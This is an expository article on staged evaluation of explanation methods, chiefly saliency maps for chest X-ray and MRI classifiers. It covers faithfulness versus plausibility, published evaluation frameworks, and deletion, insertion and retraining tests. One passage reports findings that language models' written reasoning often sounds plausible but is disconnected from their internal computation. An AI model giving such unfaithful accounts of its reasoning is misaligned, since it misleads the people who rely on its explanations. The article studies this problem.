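# Staged evaluation of explanation methods: automated metrics first, human trust studies second

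## Explanation methods and the two ways of testing them

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model and an input and returns an explanation of the model's output. People want these methods mostly for neural networks, because a network's output depends on millions of learned numbers and nobody can read a reason off them directly. Researchers test explanation methods either by computing a score automatically or by showing the explanations to people and recording what they think of them or do with them. In several published frameworks, researchers compute automated scores first, then study human trust, and return to an earlier stage after a failure.

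A model might, for example, be a network that receives a chest X-ray and returns a score for pneumonia. The explanation method is a separate procedure that draws a heatmap over the X-ray, brightest where the pixels counted most toward the score. The heatmap is the explanation. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, write the model as f, the input as x and the explanation method as e, so that the prediction is f(x) and its explanation is e(f(x)). This notation separates two possible problems, a bad model f and an explanation method e that describes f badly.

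### Three forms of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Nauta and colleagues found it to be the most common type of explanation in the research they surveyed. Feature attributions for images are usually drawn as heatmaps, also called saliency maps.

One recipe for a saliency map is the class activation map, which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, applied to chest X-rays. The last convolutional layer of their network divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and holds, for each cell, the strength X of many learned visual features, numbered by k. The map gives the cell in row i and column j the value

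Y(i,j) = Σₖ Bₖ · Xₖ(i,j) + B₀

where Bₖ is the weight that the network puts on feature k when it scores the class, and B₀ is a constant. In a network that averages over the grid before applying those weights, the mean of the 49 values is exactly the class score, so the map is just the score spread out over the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that such a map is not independent evidence about the decision it explains. Grad-CAM, which many medical imaging studies use, extends the same idea to other networks.

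A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained image-generating networks to make counterfactuals for classifiers that detect COVID-19. The networks turned COVID-negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse, and the classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. Some alterations made medical sense, such as clouding the lungs to add disease. But the networks also changed the brightness of the image borders and often added or removed text markers, neither of which made medical sense. Because such a counterfactual changes many things at once, it doesn't show which change flipped the output.

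A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that writes out its reasoning about an X-ray step by step. They fine-tuned it on text in that style, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for getting a checkable list of abnormalities right. Because such a reward depends on the list, it doesn't measure whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the list.

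### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that much of the literature had conflated. Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness more concretely for saliency maps, saying that a map should pick out all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

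An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the X-ray when they take it, and the tokens often differ between hospitals. Suppose the heatmap highlights the token and not the lungs. The explanation is implausible, because no radiologist would accept a piece of metal as a reason to diagnose pneumonia. But if the network did base its score on the token, the explanation is faithful and reveals a serious fault in the model.

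Ordinary training can produce such a network. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, and guessing gives 0.5. Zech and colleagues also trained a second network to identify the hospital. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two institutions, and its heatmaps highlighted the token. Those heatmaps explain the hospital network and not the pneumonia network, so they show only that the X-rays contained a cue the pneumonia network could have used.

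The same team got better evidence of use by setting the pneumonia rates themselves. With equal rates at both hospitals, the pneumonia network scored an AUC of 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from a third. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.641 on X-rays from the third. The network had learned something about the hospital, but not necessarily the token, since most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital it came from.

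DeGrave and colleagues found that their saliency maps frequently highlighted the markers that tell left from right, which differed in style between the COVID-positive and COVID-negative collections. To test whether the classifiers relied on these markers, they swapped markers between images and ran the classifiers again. A marker of the style more common among positives raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The maps were therefore implausible but faithful with respect to the markers, though the swap did not test the rest of the map.

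Without a check like that, a highlighted token is weak evidence that the model used it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The watermark helped to identify the animal only in the first condition, and those networks did use it, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer correlated with the animal. Yet five popular attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance in all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained at least 45% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue or noise in training explained at most 3%.

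One possible objection is that a network can respond to a watermark it never learned to exploit, in which case some of the brightness is faithful in a narrow sense. The study also used pet photographs and left out Grad-CAM, so its results may not fully apply to X-rays. Still, it gives reason to check a highlighted token with a swap test before treating it as a finding.

The opposite case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is more dangerous. A heatmap that highlights the lungs while the network relies on the token would reassure someone who should be worried. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Written explanations are prone to this problem. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that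 the reasoning language models write out often sounds plausible but is disconnected from their internal computation. One test is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) extends this test from text-only models to medical models that take images.

Improving one quality does not reliably improve the other either. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) compares ordinary training with training that also regularises the heatmaps. The regularised heatmaps were closer to the lesions on average, but three measures of faithfulness showed no consistent gain. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one training objective made models more robust to a shortcut but lowered the faithfulness score of their explanations.

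A plausible heatmap is also weak evidence that the model's diagnosis is correct. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this distinguished a network's correct alarms from its false ones. At the training hospital, the measure gave an AUC of 0.484 for their convolutional network, no better than guessing, while the model's own confidence gave 0.646. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the heatmap measure did better, at 0.618, but confidence still did best, at 0.685. Concentrating on the chest is only a minimal requirement for plausibility, and a finer measure might do better.

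### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out the standard classification of the tests. It distinguishes three levels by who takes part and what they do.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property that stands in for explanation quality and computes it. For the X-ray heatmap, a program could cover the brightest pixels and record how far the pneumonia score falls.

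Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on a simplified version of the intended application. The participants can be lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than specialists. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to be different (counterfactual simulation). For example, someone with no medical training could look at an X-ray with its heatmap and guess whether the network called it pneumonia, regardless of whether the patient had it.

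Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in its real use, with the people it is meant for, such as radiologists diagnosing patients with and without heatmaps. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include experiments in which domain experts do a shorter or partial version of the real task, so a study of radiologists reading a shortened list of cases would qualify. The study measures how well people do the task, such as how many errors the radiologists catch. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task.

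Research has leaned toward tests without people. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in five included a user study, while one in three offered only anecdotal examples. The divide partly follows disciplines. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) observe that machine-learning researchers favour numerical analysis, while researchers in human-computer interaction favour studies with human subjects.

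The distinction between automated and human tests corresponds only roughly to the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports three automated tests of heatmaps from medical vision-language models. Two of them compare the heatmap with regions marked on the image, in one case by radiologists. Agreement with a radiologist's outline measures plausibility, even when a computer calculates it. Only the third test, which covers patches of the image and reruns the model 256 times per case, tests what the model used. Every vision-language model in the study failed at least one of the three tests, and the chest X-ray classifiers that served as controls passed them all.

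A good score on the patch test does not measure whether a radiologist reads X-rays better with the heatmap than without it. No automated metric can measure this, because no people take part in the test. A faithful heatmap could still be too cluttered to use, or contain nothing the radiologist didn't already know.

Conversely, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's approval cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't show it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. Forward simulation, which asks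 users to predict the model's output instead of giving their opinion, can have the same problem. On a yes-or-no question, a user who knew the right answer could work out the model's output from whether the system highlighted words or punctuation.

### Running the tests in sequence

Neither kind of test can replace the other, so an evaluator who wants explanations that are both faithful to the model and useful to people has to run both. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó et al., 2025) argues for running automated tests first because a user's trust in an explanation is irrelevant if the explanation is unfaithful. This order is also more practical, since an automated test needs computing time, while a study with radiologists needs their working hours and often an ethics board's approval.

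In the founding paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that automated proxies are most appropriate after human experiments have validated the kind of model in question, which is close to the reverse of this order. They also allow proxies for a method that is not yet mature, which can justify starting with automated metrics. That doesn't make the proxies good ones, and in 2017 they listed which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem. A staged evaluation therefore has to test whether scores from the first stage predict what happens with people in the second. If they don't, the first stage may reject methods that would have helped and pass others that won't.

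The other question is what to repair when a stage fails. It arises because the evaluator sees a single picture that depends on both the model f and the explanation method e. Suppose radiologists reject the heatmap with the bright token. If the network relied on the token, the heatmap was faithful and the model needs retraining. If the explanation method highlights any bright, sharp-edged object, as the methods that Clark and colleagues tested seem to, then the method needs replacing and the model may be sound. The radiologists' verdict cannot resolve this blame problem, because they would reject the same picture in either case.

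## How published frameworks order the tests

### From the nested model to XAIHealth

Mohseni and colleagues divide an explanation system into three nested layers. The outer layer is the system's goals, such as helping news readers spot fake stories. The middle layer is the interface that shows users the explanations. The inner layer is the algorithm, meaning the model and the explanation method. A team designs from the outside in, because the goals determine what the interface has to show, and the interface determines what the explanation method has to produce. The team evaluates the layers in the opposite order, starting with the algorithm.

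In Mohseni and colleagues' framework, evaluation starts with the algorithm. The development team checks whether the model has learned sensible concepts and whether the explanation method is faithful to the model. It then tests the interface with users, measuring how well they understand the explanations, how satisfied they are and how accurate their mental model of the system is. Studies of the whole system come last and measure outcomes such as trust, reliance and the joint performance of person and machine. Mohseni and colleagues chose this order because errors at one stage affect the results of later ones. If the explanations are wrong, users may do badly even with a good interface, and the team will redesign the interface instead of fixing the explanations.

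The nested model has no numerical pass marks. The team first writes down requirements for each layer, then compares each round of results with them to decide whether to do another. Eight researchers worked this way for a year on a fake-news assistant. After reading through the explanations, they removed mislabelled and irrelevant articles from the data. The first user tests showed that keywords with low scores got in the way, so the team set a cut-off for displaying them. A later study of what users believed about the assistant revealed an imbalance between fake and true stories in the data, which had made the assistant's model more confident about fake ones. The human tests found faults in the display and the data but none in the explanation method. However, the team describes its own check of the explanations as a qualitative review, with no faithfulness score, so that check could have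 missed a fault in the method.

Amengual-Alcover and colleagues adapted the evaluation half of this model to healthcare and called the result XAIHealth. They start from a trained model that already performs adequately. In the pre-evaluation phase (Phase 0), the evaluator chooses explanation methods and applies them to the model. The machine-centred phase (Phase 1) covers everything the evaluator can compute without users. In principle, faithfulness matters most in this phase, but Amengual-Alcover and colleagues accept only validated metrics and found none for faithfulness, so they measure stability instead. In the human-centred phase (Phase 2), users see the prediction and the explanation on one screen, and the evaluator measures their trust, preferably from their behaviour. Monitoring continues once the system is in operation, and legal and ethical checks run through every phase.

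After a bad result in Phase 1 or Phase 2, the evaluator returns to Phase 0 and has to work out whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. If the bad result came in Phase 2, the interface may also be at fault. Evaluators set their own pass marks. In the one worked example, a chest X-ray system passed Phase 1 on stability and then failed on trust.

### The four criteria of Lago and colleagues

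Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues split the automated stage into three tests in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025). They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but their paper is a research proposal, not official guidance.

Stability, called consistency in this framework, is tested first. The evaluator adds noise to the image or rotates it slightly, as a patient's movement might, and measures how much the explanation changes. Plausibility is second, usually measured as the overlap between the heatmap and the area that experts marked, and faithfulness is third. Only a method that passes these three automated tests is tested for usefulness. For that test, medical professionals might do a task with and without the explanation while the evaluator compares their speed and accuracy. The evaluator records the results and the method's known failures on a scorecard.

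Lago and colleagues demonstrated the automated tests on a network that detects breast lesions, using two heatmap methods. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and records how much each contributed to the prediction. Eigen CAM extracts the dominant patterns from the network's internal features. The test set held 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a single lesion whose exact position the researchers knew. The network had been trained on lesions with a 7 mm radius, and the researchers tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes.

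To test stability, the researchers changed the radiation dose and rotated the images, in one example by 50 degrees. The heatmaps changed noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed the same. On plausibility, Ablation CAM's heatmaps overlapped with the true lesion far more than Eigen CAM's did. To test faithfulness, they scrambled the network's learned weights and, separately, masked the brightest area of each heatmap. Accuracy fell when they masked the area Ablation CAM highlighted but largely held when they masked Eigen CAM's area, which suggests that the network had not depended on the latter. They concluded that Ablation CAM was more faithful.

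One of Lago and colleagues' illustrations is hard to reconcile with that reasoning. In a mammogram example, masking the brightest area left the prediction unchanged but altered the heatmap a great deal, which they count as a sign of higher faithfulness. If the highlighted area had mattered to the prediction, masking it should have changed the prediction.

The demonstration didn't test usefulness, and it set no pass marks, which are left to each application. Neither method could therefore fail, and both went through all three tests. The demonstration shows that an evaluator can take these measurements, but it doesn't test the filter itself. It also gives no information about the order of the tests, because Ablation CAM beat the other method on both plausibility and faithfulness. The two measures would be expected to agree for a network that really does look for lesions, so a network that relied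 on a shortcut would have been a harder case.

### Guidelines that begin with doctors

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts with clinicians. The developer sketches several forms of explanation, such as heatmaps, similar past cases or rules, and asks clinicians which they can understand without technical knowledge. The developer then uses prototypes to check whether the chosen form fits the way clinicians reason about a case. After settling the form, the developer compares particular explanation methods on faithfulness (which the paper calls truthfulness), what the paper calls informative plausibility, and speed.

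An explanation method has informative plausibility if its explanations look reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong, so that a doctor can use the impression to catch errors. This differs from the plausibility that Lago and colleagues measure. Evaluators test for informative plausibility by checking whether plausibility scores are higher for correct predictions than for incorrect ones. Chapagai and colleagues ran this kind of test when they asked whether heatmaps concentrated on the chest distinguished a network's correct alarms from its false ones.

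Jin and colleagues applied the guidelines to 16 common heatmap methods and two tasks, grading brain tumours and finding torn knee cartilage on MRI scans. A neurosurgeon helped them choose heatmaps as an understandable form of explanation, and 30 neurosurgeons tried a prototype. The heatmaps met the guideline on understandability, mostly met the one on speed and partly met the one on clinical relevance. They failed on faithfulness and informative plausibility, and Jin and colleagues advise against using them in clinics.

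Faithfulness results can depend heavily on the task. In one of their faithfulness tests, Jin and colleagues deleted parts of the scan in the heatmap's order of importance and tracked the model's performance. If the ranking is faithful, performance drops sharply early on, which leaves a small area under the curve. They subtracted this area from the area for a random order of deletion, so a score of zero means the heatmap did no better than chance. For one brain tumour network, the best method scored 0.68 and the worst −0.02. For one knee network, the best method scored only 0.05.

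The guidelines place the study with 30 neurosurgeons before the tests that the heatmaps failed. That looks like the waste that a metrics-first order should prevent. But the study also gave Jin and colleagues something to measure. A brain MRI consists of several types of image, and the neurosurgeons wanted a heatmap to pick out both the types that mattered and the right region within each. Jin and colleagues turned this into a score:

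MSFI = Σₘ φₘ · pₘ / Σₘ φₘ

Here φₘ is how much image type m contributes to the model's performance, and pₘ is the share of that type's heatmap that falls inside the region experts marked. An evaluator can compute the score for any number of methods without asking the neurosurgeons again.

### The case for running metrics first

The simplest argument for running automated tests first is cost, and Lago and colleagues add that all three of their automated tests can run on existing data. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision support and found that clinicians' time, by contrast, is scarce. The median study had about 16 participants, and only nine studies had 30 or more.

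A little algebra shows when metrics should go first. Suppose a method has to pass both an automated test, which costs a and rejects a share r of candidates, and a human study, which costs h and rejects a share s. Running the automated test first costs a + (1 − r)h per candidate on average. The reverse order costs h + (1 − s)a. The automated test should go first whenever

a / r < h / s

If the computation costs a hundredth as much as the human study, running it first is cheaper unless the study rejects more than a hundred times as many methods. But this calculation assumes that every rejection is correct. A metric that rejected half of all methods at random would halve the cost of human studies, but it would also reject half of the good methods.

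Protecting participants is another reason to run automated tests first. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept automated proxies where experiments on people would be unethical, and Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which deliberately incorrect computer marks made readers of medical images perform worse. This argument is strongest for trials in live care, since a misleading heatmap in a study with archived X-rays wastes radiologists' time but doesn't harm patients.

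People may also rate explanations too generously. Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness, so comparing an explanation with no explanation proves little. Consistent with this, 20 of the studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed reported mostly positive attitudes among clinicians, 11 were neutral and none was negative. Mohseni and colleagues cite a related worry that developers who rely on human ratings will end up with persuasive explanations instead of transparent systems. Researchers can partly solve this without changing the order of the tests by using a better comparison, such as a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information.

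The most ambitious argument is that trust in an unfaithful explanation is worthless. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues argue that the prediction itself may then be incorrect, but this doesn't follow, since an unfaithful explanation can accompany a correct prediction. Jin and colleagues give a better reason. Doctors use how plausible an explanation looks to decide whether to accept the model's suggestion, assuming that the explanation shows how the model reached it. If it doesn't, they may reject a correct suggestion because the heatmap looks implausible, or accept a wrong one because the heatmap looks plausible.

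*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar whose participants held that evaluators must make sure an explanation is mathematically sound before running user studies. A 2026 framework for medical imaging, summarised in the trade article *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, also starts with technical robustness and builds adaptation to users on top of it.

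The argument works only if the automated stage can detect unfaithfulness, which XAIHealth's currently can't. Its case for testing in sequence rests on faithfulness, but its machine-centred phase leaves faithfulness out because it lacks a validated metric. A method can therefore reach users with a good stability score and no evidence that it is faithful. The seminar report also assumes that the model predicts well and generalises. The pneumonia network that had learned to recognise the hospital would seem to fit that description as long as the test images came from the same hospitals.

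### The case for starting with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim want human experiments to validate a metric before anyone relies on it. They propose a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people did that task with that method. Statistical analysis could then reveal which tasks have similar needs and which properties of an explanation improve performance, so evaluators would know which metric to trust for each task. Because filling each cell takes a study in a real application, they suggest trying out hypotheses on cheaper, simplified tasks.

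Their position requires results from human studies to carry over to new cases. If short decision trees have helped doctors identify patients with pneumonia, a developer has some reason to score the next decision tree by its size. But that result provides almost no evidence about heatmaps, so researchers who keep inventing new forms of explanation would have to keep repeating the human experiments.

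Human-centred designers have a different reason for starting with people. A technically sound explanation may not address anything users want to know. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes MIND-X, a method that starts from the concepts users already rely on, in this case for spotting fake reviews. The designer builds explanations from those concepts, then tests with people whether the explanations achieve their intended goals. Gambetti and colleagues also want developers to begin with the requirements of clinicians and other stakeholders, but only 12 of their 31 studies had gathered clinicians' views before development.

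The way an explanation appears on screen can matter as much as its content. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment with structured attention graphs, an alternative to heatmaps that shows how different parts of an image combine to support a classification. Participants took 140% more time with the graphs than with heatmaps. When the researchers added interactive arrows, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. A faithfulness metric probably would not detect that improvement, because the arrows changed only how the explanation was displayed.

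This argument assumes that users can say, or show by their behaviour, what they need. That is reasonable for format and relevance, but not for faithfulness, which users cannot see.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Mohseni and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both consult users before choosing a form of explanation, and both test faithfulness before testing whether explanations help people judge the model. Gambetti and colleagues accept automated proxies for an early prototype if a test with real experts follows. Discussing sketches with a few clinicians costs little, so expense is no reason to delay it. The camps mainly disagree about whether to reject a method based on a metric that nobody has validated with people. Metrics-first frameworks allow this, while Doshi-Velez and Kim generally would not.

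### Plausibility before faithfulness

Among the automated tests, Lago and colleagues put plausibility before faithfulness because an explanation that doesn't match human judgement may lack meaningful insight, whatever its connection to the model. An example in their own paper counts against this order. A hypothetical classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the image background, and an explanation highlights this information. They write that the explanation would score low on plausibility but could be highly faithful to the flawed classifier. They conclude that evaluators should test the two qualities independently, but under their sequence this explanation would fail on plausibility and never reach the faithfulness test.

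Suppose an evaluator is comparing two explanation methods on the pneumonia network described earlier, which relies on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray. Method A faithfully highlights the token, while method B highlights the lungs whatever the network does. If the evaluator tests plausibility first, A is rejected and B proceeds to the faithfulness test. If that test works, B is rejected too, and the evaluator has no usable method and no hint that the network is the problem. If the test is weak, B passes, and its heatmaps reassure the radiologists about a bad network. If the evaluator tests faithfulness first, B is rejected and A proceeds to the plausibility test. A's odd heatmap is then evidence against the network, because the evaluator already has reason to think that A describes the network correctly.

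Jin and colleagues use this second order and call truthfulness the gatekeeper of plausibility. They deny that experts' markings are a ground truth for explanations, since a faithful explanation that differs from those markings may reveal a flaw in the model or a pattern that doctors hadn't noticed. Lago and colleagues, by contrast, treat the experts' markings as the ground truth.

Lago and colleagues justify putting clinicians last on grounds of cost, and the same argument favours testing faithfulness before plausibility. On real images, a plausibility score usually requires an expert to mark the relevant regions, and Lago and colleagues suggest tracking radiologists' eye movements as well. Faithfulness can be tested without an expert, by deleting pixels and rerunning the model. The markings for plausibility can be rough, which lowers the cost. For the knee scans, a member of Jin's team with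 a medical degree drew boxes around the cartilage. The demonstration on synthetic mammograms did not show this expense, because the computer knows the position of every lesion and the markings are free.

The order that Lago and colleagues chose has some merit because they wrote the framework for clinicians, not developers, and a clinician has little use for a heatmap that highlights a metal token. If the developer has already ruled out shortcuts by other means, an implausible heatmap probably indicates a poor explanation method. An evaluator who can't rule them out would do better to run both tests on every method and consider the results together. This adds little work once the markings exist.

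Testing stability first carries the same risk to a lesser degree. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect explanation method may look somewhat unstable if the model is unstable. If rotating a mammogram makes a network rely on different features, a faithful heatmap must change, even if the network's accuracy stays the same. But a method that drew the same heatmap for every image would get a perfect stability score.

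### How often researchers reach the human stage

Most research on explanation methods seems to stop before any people take part. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of scientific literature. After excluding reviews, workshop papers and non-English papers, they found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase that suggested human involvement, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253 papers and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 (54%) had tested explanations with people. Those 128 papers make up 0.7% of the whole collection.

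The 0.7% that Suh and colleagues report is almost certainly too low. Their search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word from a fixed list, which included "experiment", "trial", "feedback" and "interview" but not "study". A paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases counted as having no human validation, as would one whose abstract said only that twelve radiologists had read the images. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but Nauta and colleagues found one in five, nearly thirty times the reported share. Part of the gap may come from the samples, since the Scopus search included any paper that mentioned the subject, not only those that introduced an explanation method.

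Neither count shows how many researchers completed both stages. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) comes closer, with a review of 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. Of these, 35% evaluated the explanations with automated metrics only, 8% ran a study with physicians and 5%, or about five papers, did both. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a survey in which most papers had not run a user study, even though 97% said that explanations serve users.

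Many existing human evaluations are weak. Among the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 papers didn't report the number of participants, many recruited college students, and several relied on two or three domain experts. Some asked participants only whether they found the output explainable, yes or no. Others asked them to choose between the new method and a baseline with grammatical errors or flawed logic, which almost any explanation method would beat.

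## Automated tests of an explanation

Most automated tests make a change and measure its effect. An evaluator can erase part of the input and record the model's output, or alter the input or the model slightly and compare the explanations before and after. Counterfactuals and written explanations imply something about how the model would answer a different input, so an evaluator can also check them by running the model on that input.

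### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two most popular faithfulness tests for heatmaps. In the deletion test, the kind Jin and colleagues ran on MRI scans, the evaluator erases pixels from most to least important and plots the model's probability for the original class. A small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. The probability should rise early, so a large area is good.

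A model with four features shows the arithmetic. Suppose it computes a patient's risk as

f(x) = 0.05·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.2·x₃ + 0.025·x₄

and the patient has x = (8, 3, 1, 4). The four terms are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the output is 1. Method A scores each feature by its term in the sum, which gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Method B scores each feature by its weight alone, which gives the order 3, 2, 1, 4. To erase a feature, the evaluator sets it to zero.

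| Order of removal | Output after 0 to 4 removals | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Method B | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Random order, on average | 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each area is calculated using straight lines between the points and a total width of 1. Method A's deletion curve has an area of (½·1.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + ½·0) / 4 = 0.375. Method A does better on both tests. Some researchers combine the two areas into one score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. Here, that gives 0.25 for method A, 0.05 for method B and 0 for a random order.

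Like Jin and colleagues, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) compares a method's curves with those for a random order. Established methods don't always do better than random. SHAP, a widely used method that divides the model's output among the features, had an average insertion score below the random baseline in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025).

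In the four-feature model, the areas under the deletion and insertion curves always add up to 1 because each feature contributes independently. In a neural network they need not, because deletion tests whether the highlighted region is necessary for the model's score, while insertion tests whether it is sufficient. For example, if either lung is enough for a network to detect pneumonia, erasing one barely lowers the score, but adding one to an empty image raises the score almost to its full value.

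The same tests work on text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the words or word fragments at a time and records how often the answer changes. This reverses the scale, so a large deletion area is good. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) avoid two common measures that remove words completely, citing evidence that they are inaccurate. They use versions that only partly mask each word instead.

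A good score on either test shows that the highlighted parts control the output for one particular sequence of erasures. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that neither test constrains the computation inside the model.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose the evaluator of the four-feature model lowers each feature by 1 instead of setting it to zero. Each removal then lowers the output by the feature's weight. Method A's deletion area becomes 0.816 and method B's becomes 0.741, so method B now scores better, although the model and both explanations have not changed.

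Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for linear models in general. If the evaluator replaces deleted features with zeros, the best methods are those that multiply weight by feature value. If the evaluator adds random noise instead, the best methods use the weight alone. Both kinds of method are valid in the linear case, but the first measures what a feature contributes compared with zero, while the second measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature. They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image network and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted features. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as the absence of a feature before interpreting a deletion score.

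The second difficulty is that a half-erased image is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may fall either because the evidence has gone or because the image is strange. Erasure can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that an oval patch on a plain canvas could lead a network to classify the image as a balloon. For the insertion test, they therefore added pixels to a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For the deletion test, they kept a constant fill, because a good network can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

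Picard and colleagues measured how unusual these images were to the network. Images far outside the normal range contributed 80% of the insertion score, while fairly normal images contributed 80% of the deletion score. Insertion gave more stable rankings across 11 fills, but they attribute this to the abnormal images, since a heatmap scores well if it quickly brings the image back into the normal range. None of the existing fills they tested both removed the information and kept the image normal. They propose a new fill, an artificial image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero. It improves the trade-off but must be computed separately for each network.

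*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) introduces remove and retrain (ROAR). The evaluator erases a set share of each image's pixels, starting with those the explanation method scores highest, then trains a new network on the erased images and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues repeat the training five times for each explanation method and each share. Because the new network was trained on erased images, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried information that the remaining ones did not.

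ROAR can be a demanding test. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop for three methods until each had selected 70% of the pixels for removal. Grad-CAM did much better, perhaps partly because its maps are smooth. Smoothing another method's maps also improved that method's results. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

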